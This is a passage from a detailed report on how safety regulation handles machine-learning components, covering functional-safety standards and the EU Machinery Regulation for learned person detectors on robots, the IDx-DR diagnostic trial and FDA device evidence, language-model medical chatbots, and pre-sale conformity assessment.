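Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the scanner with cameras and a neural network that recognises people. This makes commercial sense because the robot would no longer stop for every stray box, and the cameras could detect an arm reaching down from a shelf, which a scanner sweeping a single plane near the floor would miss. But two assumptions behind the performance level no longer hold.

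The development process assumes a complete specification, but TR 5469 explains that in machine learning the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification. Reviewers can still check that the software multiplies and adds correctly. But no line of code defines a person, so they cannot trace a requirement such as "detect someone crouching" to any part of the program. Fixing one problem may also create another. Adding pictures of crouching people to the training data may change how the network responds to people pushing trolleys, so nobody can verify each countermeasure separately.

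The failure-rate calculation covers only failures in which something breaks. A network can miss a person in a dark coat in front of a dark rack even when every chip works and every instruction runs as written. A failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the computer is excellent, but it doesn't measure such misses.

If the robot meets ten people an hour and the network misses one person in a thousand, it misses someone roughly every 100 hours, a rate 10,000 times the upper limit for level d. To stay within the limit, the network would have to miss fewer than one person in ten million, and showing that by testing would take a very long time. ISO 13849-1 contains no instruction to include these misses in the calculation, so a manufacturer could correctly calculate level d for a robot that often fails to detect people.

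Duplicating the equipment protects against hardware failures better than against recognition errors. If two processors run the same network on the same images, both will miss the dark coat, and comparing their outputs will show no disagreement. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype with two parallel channels and presents it as a path towards category 3 and level d. The paper acknowledges that AI perception is probabilistic while the standards expect deterministic behaviour. Two channels can keep the robot safe when one processor fails, but they catch recognition errors only when they err on different images. To make this more likely, TR 5469 suggests using different training data, labelling rules, development teams and types of sensor.

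### What the new AI documents add

ISO 13849-1 offers no way to close the gap. DGUV points out that the standard's software section has no specific requirements for AI. ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in 2024. It goes further, but as a technical report it describes methods without setting requirements.

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their influence on safety. A network that decides when the robot must stop has usage level A1, and one that only checks whether the scanner's window is dirty has level A2. Level B covers AI tools that engineers use while developing the safety function. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly, such as a route planner that makes the robot brake for people more often by choosing busier aisles. Level D covers AI separated from the safety function well enough to have no effect on it.

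The report then sorts the technology by how far engineers can assure its safety. In class I, existing safety standards are enough. In class II, engineers can fill the gaps with extra methods, such as linking test data to each identified hazard and checking that the data cover enough variations of that hazard. In class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. A network can fall into more than one class, because ordinary methods can verify its mathematical libraries but not what it has learned. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall mostly into class II or III.

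A footnote to the table that combines the two scales restricts learning at levels A to C to development and allows learning during operation only at level D. A person detector that keeps learning in the warehouse therefore could not be part of the safety function, but a frozen one could be acceptable if its developers can justify class II.

ISO and IEC are now preparing requirements in the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. According to BSI, the British standards body, they are doing so because existing general safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. The series began as one document, but *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a project page of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), shows that ISO closed that project in May 2024 and that three parts replaced it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 1, on requirements, as a companion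 to existing safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 examples.

By mid-2026 all three were still in preparation. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 had closed in April, according to ISS. Once published, the series would give manufacturers a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Regulation only if a European version became a harmonised standard.

### What Annex III requires of machines that learn

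The Machinery Regulation will apply whether or not these documents are ready. According to the preamble, the risk assessment under Annex III should cover software updates that the manufacturer already foresees at the time of sale, as well as hazards from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. If the robot's route planner will learn faster routes, the manufacturer has to consider beforehand whether it might learn to pass close to a packing table. If a frozen detector gets worse because the warehouse changes its lamps, the drift is unintended, so the manufacturer's duty comes from the general obligation to consider foreseeable conditions of use.

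The more specific rules are in section 1.2.1, on control systems. Under one that applies to every machine, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. The rule expressly covers the machine's learning phase.

The rule's effect on the robot depends on which component learns. A planner may keep improving its routes as long as it cannot change the distance at which the robot stops for people. A person detector that keeps learning is much harder to make compliant, because almost any change to its parameters could make it miss someone it used to detect. If a network's parameters count as "settings or rules", which seems the natural reading, the manufacturer would have to show that no possible change to them could be dangerous. It would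 probably freeze the parameters before sale instead.

The legislators did not ban learned safety functions altogether. Annex II's examples of safety components include components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. These components need outside assessment before sale.

Three further rules apply only to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed for varying levels of autonomy.

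The first is that the control system must not make the machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For the robot, the manufacturer could program a map of permitted aisles and a maximum speed for each, and have a separate controller enforce them. An inspector can test this easily, but a robot that obeys these limits can still hit someone standing in a permitted aisle.

Manufacturers must also make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for one year. A separate log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. Both serve only to demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request, so section 1.2.1 doesn't oblige anyone to check the data for near misses. It also doesn't specify whether the record must include camera images. Without images, the record may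 read "path clear" both when the system misses a person and when the aisle is empty.

Finally, it must be possible "at all times to correct" the machine to maintain its inherent safety. A manufacturer might meet this requirement by providing a way to reload an earlier version of the network or to switch learning off. The Regulation does not define correction or set a deadline for it.

A line in section 1.2.1 is stricter than any of these, requiring that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". If failing to detect a person counts as an error in the logic, no neural network can meet this requirement on its own. The manufacturer could rely on the principle that a machine need only come as close to an objective as the state of the art allows. It would be safer to add something that catches the network's errors before they become dangerous.

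### A monitor around the learned part

The usual way to do this is to let the learned component run the machine while a simple, separately verified device monitors it. In robotics the best-known example is *speed and separation monitoring*, which slows or stops a robot as a person approaches. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, which ISO has since merged into ISO 10218, its main industrial robot standard.

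Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, give the minimum distance as

*R* = *v* × *t* + *h* × (*t* + *v*/*a*) + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

Here *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the reaction time of the safety equipment, *a* is the braking deceleration and *h* is a person's walking speed, which engineers assume to be 1.6 metres per second. The first term is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake. The second is how far the person walks towards the robot before it stops. The third is the braking distance, and *C* allows for measurement error and for the part of a body that may enter the zone before the sensor responds. The formula extends the one for light curtains to a machine that itself moves towards the person.

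Engineers can also solve it for *v*, which gives the highest safe speed at any distance. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 25 cm. With the same values, the warehouse robot could travel at its full 1.5 metres per second if nothing were within 2.13 metres. At a distance of 1 metre it would have to slow to 0.56 metres per second, and at 49 cm it would have to stop.

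A certified laser scanner measures the distance, wheel sensors measure the speed, and a short program compares them. None of these uses the neural network that steers the robot. The scanner doesn't have to recognise a person, because the robot stops for any object. A manufacturer can calculate a failure rate for the hardware and review the program line by line. If the network drifts, receives an update or keeps learning, the robot will still stop at the same distance, as long as the brakes, floor and load are within the limits the engineers assumed.

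TR 5469 gives an example of how a learned safe distance can fail. If someone increases a machine's speed and the model does not account for it, the learned distance becomes too short, although the sensor data look the same. With the formula, an engineer enters the new value of *v* and gets a longer distance.

A related arrangement uses a back-up controller. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (2025), which draws on TR 5469, applies it to heavy mobile machines. A deep neural network controls the motion, and a monitoring layer checks whether performance has fallen below a fixed threshold. If it has, a conventional controller can take over.

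Such a monitor works only if it can measure the danger without the learned component and has a safe action to take. For a wheeled robot on a flat floor, the safe action is to stop. Ding and colleagues show why this fails for a humanoid robot, which falls over if someone cuts its power while it is walking. They surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with certified equipment, including a light curtain and a safety controller, and could account for every step up to the stop command. But the robot can halt safely only if its own balancing program keeps working. They had no failure rate for that program, so they did not claim a performance level for the whole safety function.

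### What monitors cost

A monitor based on worst-case assumptions will often stop the machine. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can restrict a learned component so much that it behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using a learned component.

Parma and colleagues simulated a severe case, in which a robot arm repeated a pick-and-place task close to recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds. With a standard speed and separation monitor, the arm averaged 15% of its intended speed and completed 41 laps. With a filter that used the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot, it completed 994 laps.

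The comparison overstates the benefit of better prediction. The standard monitor kept the arm on its planned path, so the arm could only slow down or wait, while the filter also let it swerve. Swerving added a risk, since an arm that leaves its path may hit nearby equipment or confuse the operator. A second version of the filter limited the swerving and reduced the average path error by 63%. Both filters used body positions that software estimated from camera images, with a radar-camera sensor as a check in the test set-up. Their safety guarantee therefore depends on those positions being right, while a fixed scanner zone does not need them.

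Bajrami and colleagues found a smaller gain in two working factory cells. A camera and a learned model recorded where people walked over several shifts, and software then calculated how often protective zones of different sizes would have stopped the robot. A larger zone lets the robot move faster, but passers-by trigger more stops. In one cell the team reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average.

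The learned model produced a recommendation, which a safety engineer reviewed, and played no part in stopping the robot. The new zone still had to satisfy the distance formula. An error by the camera could therefore make the recommendation less useful without making the cell less safe. The companies had insisted on this separation before allowing the camera into a working cell. The same design would suit a warehouse, where a learned model could suggest quieter routes or better speed limits for an engineer to approve.

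Two cells are a small sample, and confidentiality agreements kept the detailed data private. Still, 9% may be closer than the laboratory figures to what a factory can expect. Bajrami and colleagues cite earlier work in which zones that changed continuously with the robot's movement cut task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone, but that work assumed ideal detection of people. They also cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% said safety standards limit performance.

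Factories may be unwilling to change even when the gain is proven. The team could not find any test customers beyond the first two companies, and those two were reluctant to alter a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change required a new risk assessment. In the survey, only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation.

### When the network is the detector

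The approach fails if only the learned component can detect the person. For example, the warehouse robot might rely on its cameras while a separate program enforces the safe distance. The program can calculate the stopping distance correctly, but if the network misses the person, the program has no measured distance to compare it with.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory system with this design. A neural network used three-dimensional sensor data to estimate whether anything occupied the zones around a robot's workstation. The robot stopped if the network judged more than 0.1% of the inner zone to be occupied, and slowed to 70% of its normal speed if only the outer zone was occupied. The monitor intervened repeatedly as workers came to load and unload materials. Its developers describe it as a research prototype and say that certification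 would need more rigorous validation. The 0.1% threshold makes the system sensitive to whatever the network detects, but it offers no protection when the network misses an object entirely.

Tests of robots in public places show the same difference between types of sensor. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that a cleaning robot in a pedestrian underpass stopped in front of a staircase after its laser scanner detected the edge. In a park-cleaning trial, visual detection missed the leg of a charcoal grill. A robot in a library test detected most objects, but its camera had no safety rating, so the testers gave more weight to its safety-rated bumper.

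A manufacturer can keep the scanner and add cameras. *Near-Field Perception for Safety Enhancement of Autonomous Mobile Robots in Manufacturing Environments* (2025) describes an added layer of low-cost cameras and warning lights that covers eight zones around a factory robot. If the cameras can only cause extra stops, their errors do not weaken the scanner's protection, and the arrangement resembles TR 5469's usage level C. Letting the network overrule the scanner, for example to keep the robot moving when it classifies an obstacle as an empty box, would prevent many unnecessary stops, but the network would then be deciding whether the robot stops for a person, which is level A1.

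Without a scanner, the remaining independent device may be a bumper that cuts the power on contact, and whether that is enough depends on the robot's speed. With the reaction time and braking used above, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second travels about 6 cm after touching someone, which a soft bumper could absorb, but at 1.5 metres per second it travels about 68 cm. The manufacturer can therefore slow the robot until hitting a person the network has missed causes no serious harm, an approach the Machinery Regulation's order of countermeasures also favours. To keep the higher speed, the manufacturer has to show how often the network misses people, and ISO 13849-1 has no method for calculating that.

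## Medical devices: how clinical performance is set and shown

Diagnostic tests are wrong about some patients even when nothing has broken, so medicine has long had a way to count the people a working detector misses. A manufacturer tries the test on people whose condition doctors have established by a more accurate examination, and counts the errors. But medical device law has no equivalent of the performance levels for machinery, so it sets no general limit on errors.

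### Benefit against risk

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), starts its list of essential requirements in Annex I with performance. Devices must achieve "the performance intended by their manufacturer" and suit their intended purpose. Any risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient, given the state of the art.

US law requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* requires both to be judged for the people the device is meant for and the conditions of use on its label. In its regulations under this law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2012) considers a device safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it will produce clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target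 population.

A single failure rate would not suit all medical devices because they vary so much. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) cites an estimate of two million kinds, from sticking plasters to pacemakers. The acceptable rate also depends on the device's benefit, since the patient who bears the risk usually receives the benefit too. A test that misses one cancer in five may be valuable if there is no other test, but unacceptable if a better one is available. By contrast, a worker whom a warehouse robot might hit gets no health benefit from the robot, so engineers can set a limit by looking at the risk alone.

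Most US manufacturers use the 510(k) procedure, in which they show that their device is *substantially equivalent* to one already legally on the market rather than argue the whole balance of benefit and risk from the beginning. Broadly, the new device must have the same intended use as the existing one, called the predicate, and be as safe and effective. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device found equivalent falls into the same risk class as the predicate and has to meet the same requirements. If no suitable predicate exists, a manufacturer can make a De Novo request, in which FDA assesses the device itself and creates a new device type. Later manufacturers can use that device as their predicate, so the evidence FDA accepts for the first device of a type matters a great deal.

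### Where the numbers come from

Most performance figures for a diagnostic device come from comparing its results with a *reference standard*, the best available way to establish whether each patient has the condition. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative.

EU law measures a device against the performance its manufacturer intends, so the first figures come from the manufacturer's own claims. A manufacturer that claims less has less to prove, but a device with very modest claims may not offer enough benefit to justify its risk. The manufacturer then turns the claims into *endpoints*, the results a study must reach, and often discusses them with the regulator. For devices in the highest US risk class, a manufacturer can ask FDA to specify in writing what type of evidence it will need,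 and FDA is normally bound by its answer.

FDA can also write numbers into *special controls*, the conditions that apply to every device of a medium-risk type. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy limits for sensors that track blood sugar in people with diabetes. More than 85% of a sensor's readings below 70 mg/dL, a low level, must be within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement, and the manufacturer must show this with 95% confidence. In the manufacturer's study, no sensor may read above 180 mg/dL when the true value is below 70, because the patient might then take insulin when their blood sugar is already too low.

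The glucose rule is about as specific as a performance-based requirement can be without dictating the design. FDA could write it because laboratories can measure blood sugar precisely and doctors know which errors are dangerous.

### IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes in the US have eye examinations as often as recommended. IDx-DR, from the Iowa company IDx, was designed to test people with diabetes at their usual clinic. Staff photograph each eye twice, and software on a remote server reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No doctor interprets the photographs. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

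*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision. The software uses separate detectors, most of them neural networks, for different signs of damage such as bleeding and fatty deposits. Another learned program combines their outputs into a yes or no. IDx paid for the trial, and FDA had input on the endpoints and the statistics. An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept IdX from accessing it until the end, so the model did not change during the trial.

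The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. For the reference standard, certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a Wisconsin reading centre graded the pictures by majority vote, without seeing the software's answers.

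IDx-DR and the reading centre both produced a usable result for 819 people:

| | Trial had to rule out | Threshold | Result | Lower confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | below 75% | 85% | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 81.1% |
| Specificity | below 77.5% | 82.5% | 89.5% (556 of 621) | 86.5% |

People usually cite 85% and 82.5% as the standard that IDx-DR met, and the measured results did exceed both. But the statistical test was easier than that. The investigators had planned the trial on the assumption that the device would perform at about those levels, and the results had to rule out much lower ones. The trial made a true sensitivity below 75% very unlikely, but it is compatible with a true sensitivity of 83%. (How many patients a trial needs is a matter for a later section.)

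Another 40 people had no usable reference reading. When the investigators assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%. The software rejected the photographs of a further 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. The label therefore tells clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that an almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory. They say sensitivity fell to 87% because the reference standard was more demanding, newly trained staff took the photographs and the patients were a less selected group. The two systems were nearly the same, so most of the ten-point difference came from the test conditions.

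A smaller study checked repeatability, which the court in *Chrysler* had required of car safety tests. *IDx-DR*, a copy of FDA's decision summary from the software consultancy Innolitics, reports that three operators photographed 24 people ten times each on two cameras. The software gave the same answer every time for 23 people and nine times out of ten for the other.

FDA then created a device type for retinal diagnostic software. Its special controls, in eCFR's *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*, require manufacturers to measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under anticipated conditions of use, and to report them with confidence intervals. Manufacturers must also test how results vary with the user and the camera, train users, and define how much technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule sets no minimum accuracy. The 85% and 82.5% thresholds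 applied only to a single trial, so a later manufacturer has to make its case from its own results and those of its predicate device.

The rule describes the device type as containing an "adaptive algorithm", although the software in the trial could not adapt. The same kind of evidence would be hard to produce for a version that learns continuously. FDA requires the test device in a well-controlled investigation to be standardised in its design and performance, and a model that changes from one patient to the next is hard to describe as standardised.

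### The same accuracy in a different clinic

Patients and doctors want to know how likely a given result is to be right. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are correct, and the *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are correct. Both depend on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the condition. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and prevalence *p*, the positive predictive value is

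*PPV* = *Se* × *p* / (*Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*))

In the trial, 198 of 819 people had the disease, about 24%. The table applies IDx-DR's measured sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 people at that prevalence and at two lower ones:

| Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 211 | 31 | 79 | 73% | 96% |
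| 10% | 87 | 13 | 94 | 48% | 98% |
| 5% | 44 | 6 | 99 | 31% | 99% |

At 5% prevalence, more than two-thirds of the people referred to an eye specialist do not have the disease, although the software is as accurate as before. The trial's prevalence was partly a result of its design, because the investigators recruited extra people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. Of the 500 people who joined without this selection, 97 (about 19%) had the disease. At that prevalence, the positive predictive value would fall to 67%.

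The calculation assumes that sensitivity stays the same, but sensitivity could also be lower in a clinic where most cases are mild. IDx-DR found everyone with the more advanced stages of retinopathy, so its misses were among the milder cases.

Harm also depends on the software's decision threshold, the score at which it reports disease. In the trial, IDx-DR was right about 729 of 819 people, an overall accuracy of 89%. If a stricter threshold had produced 20 fewer false alarms but raised the number of missed cases from 25 to 45, accuracy would still have been 89%. Another common measure, the area under the curve, would not have changed either, because it summarises performance across all thresholds. The choice of measure in a legal requirement therefore matters almost as much as the required value.

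A device's benefit also depends on whether patients act on the result. If IDx-DR flags 87 of 100 people with the disease and half of those flagged see a specialist, about 44 get examined. A less sensitive device that flags 75 would do more good in a clinic that books the appointment on the spot and so gets 80% of those flagged to attend, because 60 people would get examined.

FDA's reasoning relied on assumptions about how patients would behave. According to Innolitics, FDA considered a missed case tolerable partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, patients would be screened again, and they should still see an eye specialist. A false alarm would lead only to an examination that the patient should have every year anyway. This is reasonable for patients who keep their appointments, but the device is most useful for people who skip eye examinations, and a missed case is least likely to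 be caught soon in that group.

### How manufacturers have tested recent devices

IDx-DR's evidence is unusual. FDA had issued 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled devices by June 2026, 977 of them since the start of 2023, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 96% went through 510(k). Only 40 were De Novo decisions like the one for IDx-DR, and 21 went through premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. Three-quarters of all the authorisations were in radiology.

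An August 2026 survey, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered clinical trials for 34 (2.5%) of the devices cleared by the end of 2025. Thirty of the trials were prospective, meaning that the investigators enrolled patients before collecting the results. In radiology, 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial.

The other devices may still have been tested, since a manufacturer can run software on stored scans with known diagnoses without registering a trial. For a program that only marks a scan for a radiologist, this may be a sensible way to measure sensitivity. But stored scans can't show whether new staff take usable pictures or whether doctors act on the output. As the title indicates, evidence on whether patients end up healthier is rarer still.

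Evidence on different groups of patients is also thin. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of radiology products on sale, and 77 gave both the make-up of a demographic group and the product's results for it. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no product in Japan whose public documents gave results by age, sex or ethnicity. The documents for three products gave results by scanner brand. One of these products, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on one brand and 69% on another, and its false alarms ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient. Hospitals choosing a product see only the public documents, although regulators may have seen more.

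A trial that checks subgroups may still have too few people in them to reveal a difference. IDx-DR's investigators found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, but only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian. At the trial's overall prevalence, about three of them would have had the disease.

The later retinal devices have a better record than most. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* page lists clearances for AEYE Health, Eyenuk and Digital Diagnostics, the company now behind IDx-DR. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE's device in more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes how Digital Diagnostics tested a new version with a cheaper handheld camera at eight primary care sites in 2023. This small group of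 products suggests that special controls can maintain the quality of evidence without setting a minimum accuracy, as long as they specify what manufacturers must measure and under which conditions.

The European Commission found that the Medical Device Regulation's stricter requirements for clinical evidence were helping to make devices safer, but at high and often disproportionate cost. Its proposed reform would reduce that burden. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the same proposal would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

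### Devices that answer in free text

IDx-DR accepts four photographs of a fixed type and gives one of two answers, or none if the photographs are poor. A device built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text, may accept any message and reply in any words. Suppose a chatbot for people with diabetes receives the message "My sight has been blurry since Tuesday. Can it wait until my check-up?" A good reply could tell the patient to get an examination this week, or could first ask whether the blurring affects one eye or both. A tester therefore has no single correct answer to compare the reply with, and cannot list every question patients might ask.

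A manufacturer could avoid the problem by restricting the output. If the model only marks each referral letter as urgent or routine, specialists can classify the same letters and the usual measures apply. But the manufacturer would then give up much of what makes a language model attractive.

Alternatively, a panel of doctors could grade the replies against written criteria, such as whether the reply recommends urgent care when the patient needs it. The reference standard for IDx-DR also depended on human judgment, but those experts graded the patients' eyes rather than the device's output, so IDx could use the same pictures and grades to test its next version. A panel that grades replies has to start again with each new version because the replies will be different. A second language model could grade the replies more cheaply, but someone would then have to establish how accurately it grades.

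Average scores are also risky here. A reply with nine correct statements and one wrong insulin dose is 90% correct but could kill someone. A regulator could partly address this as the glucose rule does, by setting a separate and much stricter limit for a short list of dangerous errors. The measured error rate would still depend on which messages the testers chose and how they worded them. To test repeatability, they would have to ask the same question in many wordings and continue through whole conversations.

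The manufacturer can also measure what happens to patients. In a randomised trial of a chatbot for depression, investigators could compare patients' symptoms after eight weeks with those of a control group, without deciding what each reply should have been. Such a trial probably gives the best evidence of benefit, but it is slow, and an average improvement can hide rare replies that encourage self-harm.

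FDA has approached these devices cautiously. In October 2024 three of its officials, including then-commissioner Robert Califf, wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that the agency had not yet authorised a large language model. They warned that even software for summarising consultations can add a diagnosis that nobody discussed. The following month, FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, what evidence manufacturers of devices with generative AI should provide before sale, how they should manage the risks, and how they should monitor the devices afterwards.

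The committee returned to the subject in November 2025, this time for mental health, a use for which FDA had not authorised any generative AI device. FDA asked the members to consider an imaginary prescription chatbot that treats adults with depression, and then versions with fewer restrictions, such as one sold without a prescription. Much of the discussion was about whether such a product would recognise a suicidal patient and when a human should step in. FDA may have authorised generative AI devices since these statements, and counts of AI devices by specialty and route to market don't show how many contain a language model.

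### Is intended purpose too narrow a frame?

All of these tests start from the device's intended purpose, and critics object that this lets the manufacturer choose which harms count. In the IDx-DR trial, six people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, received a negative result. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had some form of glaucoma. An eye specialist might have noticed the sign, but the trial counted none of these results as errors because IDx-DR's purpose is to detect retinopathy.

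The objection is more serious for language models. A company that sells a general chatbot and disclaims any medical use will normally stay outside device law, however many people ask the chatbot about their symptoms, while a competitor that honestly declares a medical purpose has to pay for clinical studies.

Defenders of the current approach reply that nobody can measure a device's accuracy without specifying its purpose. The purpose determines which patients belong in the study, what the reference standard is and which mistakes matter. It also limits where doctors should use the device. FDA required IDx-DR's label to warn that the device does not screen for glaucoma, and a patient who would otherwise have had no eye examination is no worse off for that gap. Manufacturers also cannot define the purpose entirely as they like, since FDA considers uses suggested in their advertising, and the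 EU's Medical Device Regulation requires risk management to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse.

The reply is convincing for a device like IDx-DR, whose inputs and outputs keep it close to its stated purpose. It is less convincing for a general chatbot, because the user chooses the purpose with each message, and the rule on foreseeable misuse applies only to products that already count as medical devices. Regulators could treat widespread medical use as evidence of a medical purpose. They would then have to decide how widespread that use must be, and what reference standard to apply to a use the company did not design for.

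## Checks before sale, and unsafe products that passed them

Nobody can check every unit of a product under every condition of use before it goes on sale. Assessors instead examine evidence such as documents, a specimen or the manufacturer's quality system, and infer from it that the units customers receive will be safe. This inference is sometimes wrong, and a learned component can make it harder to justify.

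### What the assessor sees

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets out checking procedures known as modules. Under module A, internal production control, no outsider examines anything before sale. The manufacturer writes the technical documentation, makes sure that production follows it, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on each machine. It must keep the documents for at least ten years in case an authority asks for them.

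In EU type-examination (module B), a notified body studies the documents and tests one or more specimens that represent the planned production. If the product follows a harmonised standard, the body checks that the manufacturer applied it correctly. If not, the body judges whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential requirement. Under module C, the manufacturer then declares, with no further outside check, that every unit it builds matches the approved type.

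Under full quality assurance (module H), the notified body mainly assesses the firm. It audits how the firm designs, builds and tests its machines, visits the premises, reads the technical documentation for one model in each category, and returns for periodic audits. Under unit verification (module G), the body tests the individual machine that the customer will receive.

In the US, the checks required before sale depend on the product. Cars need only the manufacturer's own certification. For most medical devices that need review before sale, FDA staff read the manufacturer's test results but do not normally test the device themselves.

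| Form of checking | What an outsider sees before sale | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration (module A) | Nothing | Every unit is as the manufacturer describes it |
| Type-examination (modules B and C) | Design documents and specimens | Later units match the specimens |
| Quality system approval (module H) | The firm's procedures and documents for sample models | A firm with good procedures builds safe machines |
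| Unit verification (module G) | The unit itself | The unit will go on behaving as it did in the test |
| US self-certification of cars | Nothing | Cars that NHTSA never buys match those it tests |
| US premarket review of medical devices | The manufacturer's test results | Units on sale perform like the version in the tests |

Unit verification requires no inference from one machine to another, but it still requires an inference from the machine as tested to the same machine later. If a notified body tests a robot with a continuously learning detector on Monday, the certificate describes the parameters the robot had that day, which further learning can change.

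Type certificates expire after five years at most, but renewal may not catch such changes. If the manufacturer confirms that the type, the relevant standards and the state of the art are unchanged, and the notified body agrees, the body renews the certificate without any tests. Suppose a manufacturer trained a person detector in 2027 on pictures of warehouse staff in yellow vests and then froze it, and by 2032 most warehouses have switched to dark vests. The type is unchanged, so the body could renew the certificate without anyone testing the detector on dark vests.

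### Which learned components need an outside check

Most machines need only module A. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. Part B includes many hand-fed metal presses, as well as protective devices that detect people, such as light curtains. Manufacturers of Part B products may use module A only if they follow harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, that cover all the relevant essential requirements.

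Manufacturers of Part A products always need a notified body. Four of the six Part A categories are mechanical, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with such a system embedded. A press with an ordinary light curtain can therefore go on sale without an outside check if suitable standards exist, but the same press with a learned hand detector needs one, at least if the detector counts as self-evolving, which is disputed for frozen models.

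Article 6(7) sets the criteria for Part A. A category belongs there if it presents a serious inherent potential risk and at least one of these conditions holds:

- No harmonised standards or Commission specifications cover the relevant essential requirements.
- Similar serious accidents or damage to health keep occurring because of risks that remain after protective measures.
- Manufacturers keep misapplying the standards, and market inspections have not led to much improvement.
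- Methods of risk assessment are uncertain for a new category of machine or a new technology.

The first and last conditions fit learned safety functions best. In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC's machinery representative knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, according to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025). He suggested this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. If so, there can be few accident records to learn from. Risk assessment is uncertain too, since ISO 13849-1 has no method for calculating how often a network will miss a person.

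Both conditions could be temporary. The Commission can move a category from one part of Annex I to the other by delegated act. If committees write standards for learned detectors and engineers agree on how to estimate missed detections, the category would probably belong in Part B. A manufacturer that followed the standards could then certify its detector without an outside assessor.

Until then, the outside check partly makes up for the missing standards, but the notified body lacks those standards too. In unit verification, the Regulation requires the notified body to decide which tests are appropriate if no standard or specification exists. Two notified bodies could therefore demand quite different evidence for the same detector.

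### What the notified bodies have agreed

Notified bodies for machinery try to limit such differences through recommendation sheets, which they apply as general guidance. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), by the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, contains three sheets that matter for learned components.

Under Sheet 00.513, when a machine has an embedded learned safety system, the notified body assesses only that system. This follows the wording of Annex I and limits the cost, but a warehouse robot's safety depends on its detector and its brakes together. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and decelerating at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 45 cm to brake. With brakes half as strong, it needs 90 cm, and a detector set for the shorter distance will trigger the stop too late. The manufacturer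 has to notice this in its own assessment of the rest of the robot.

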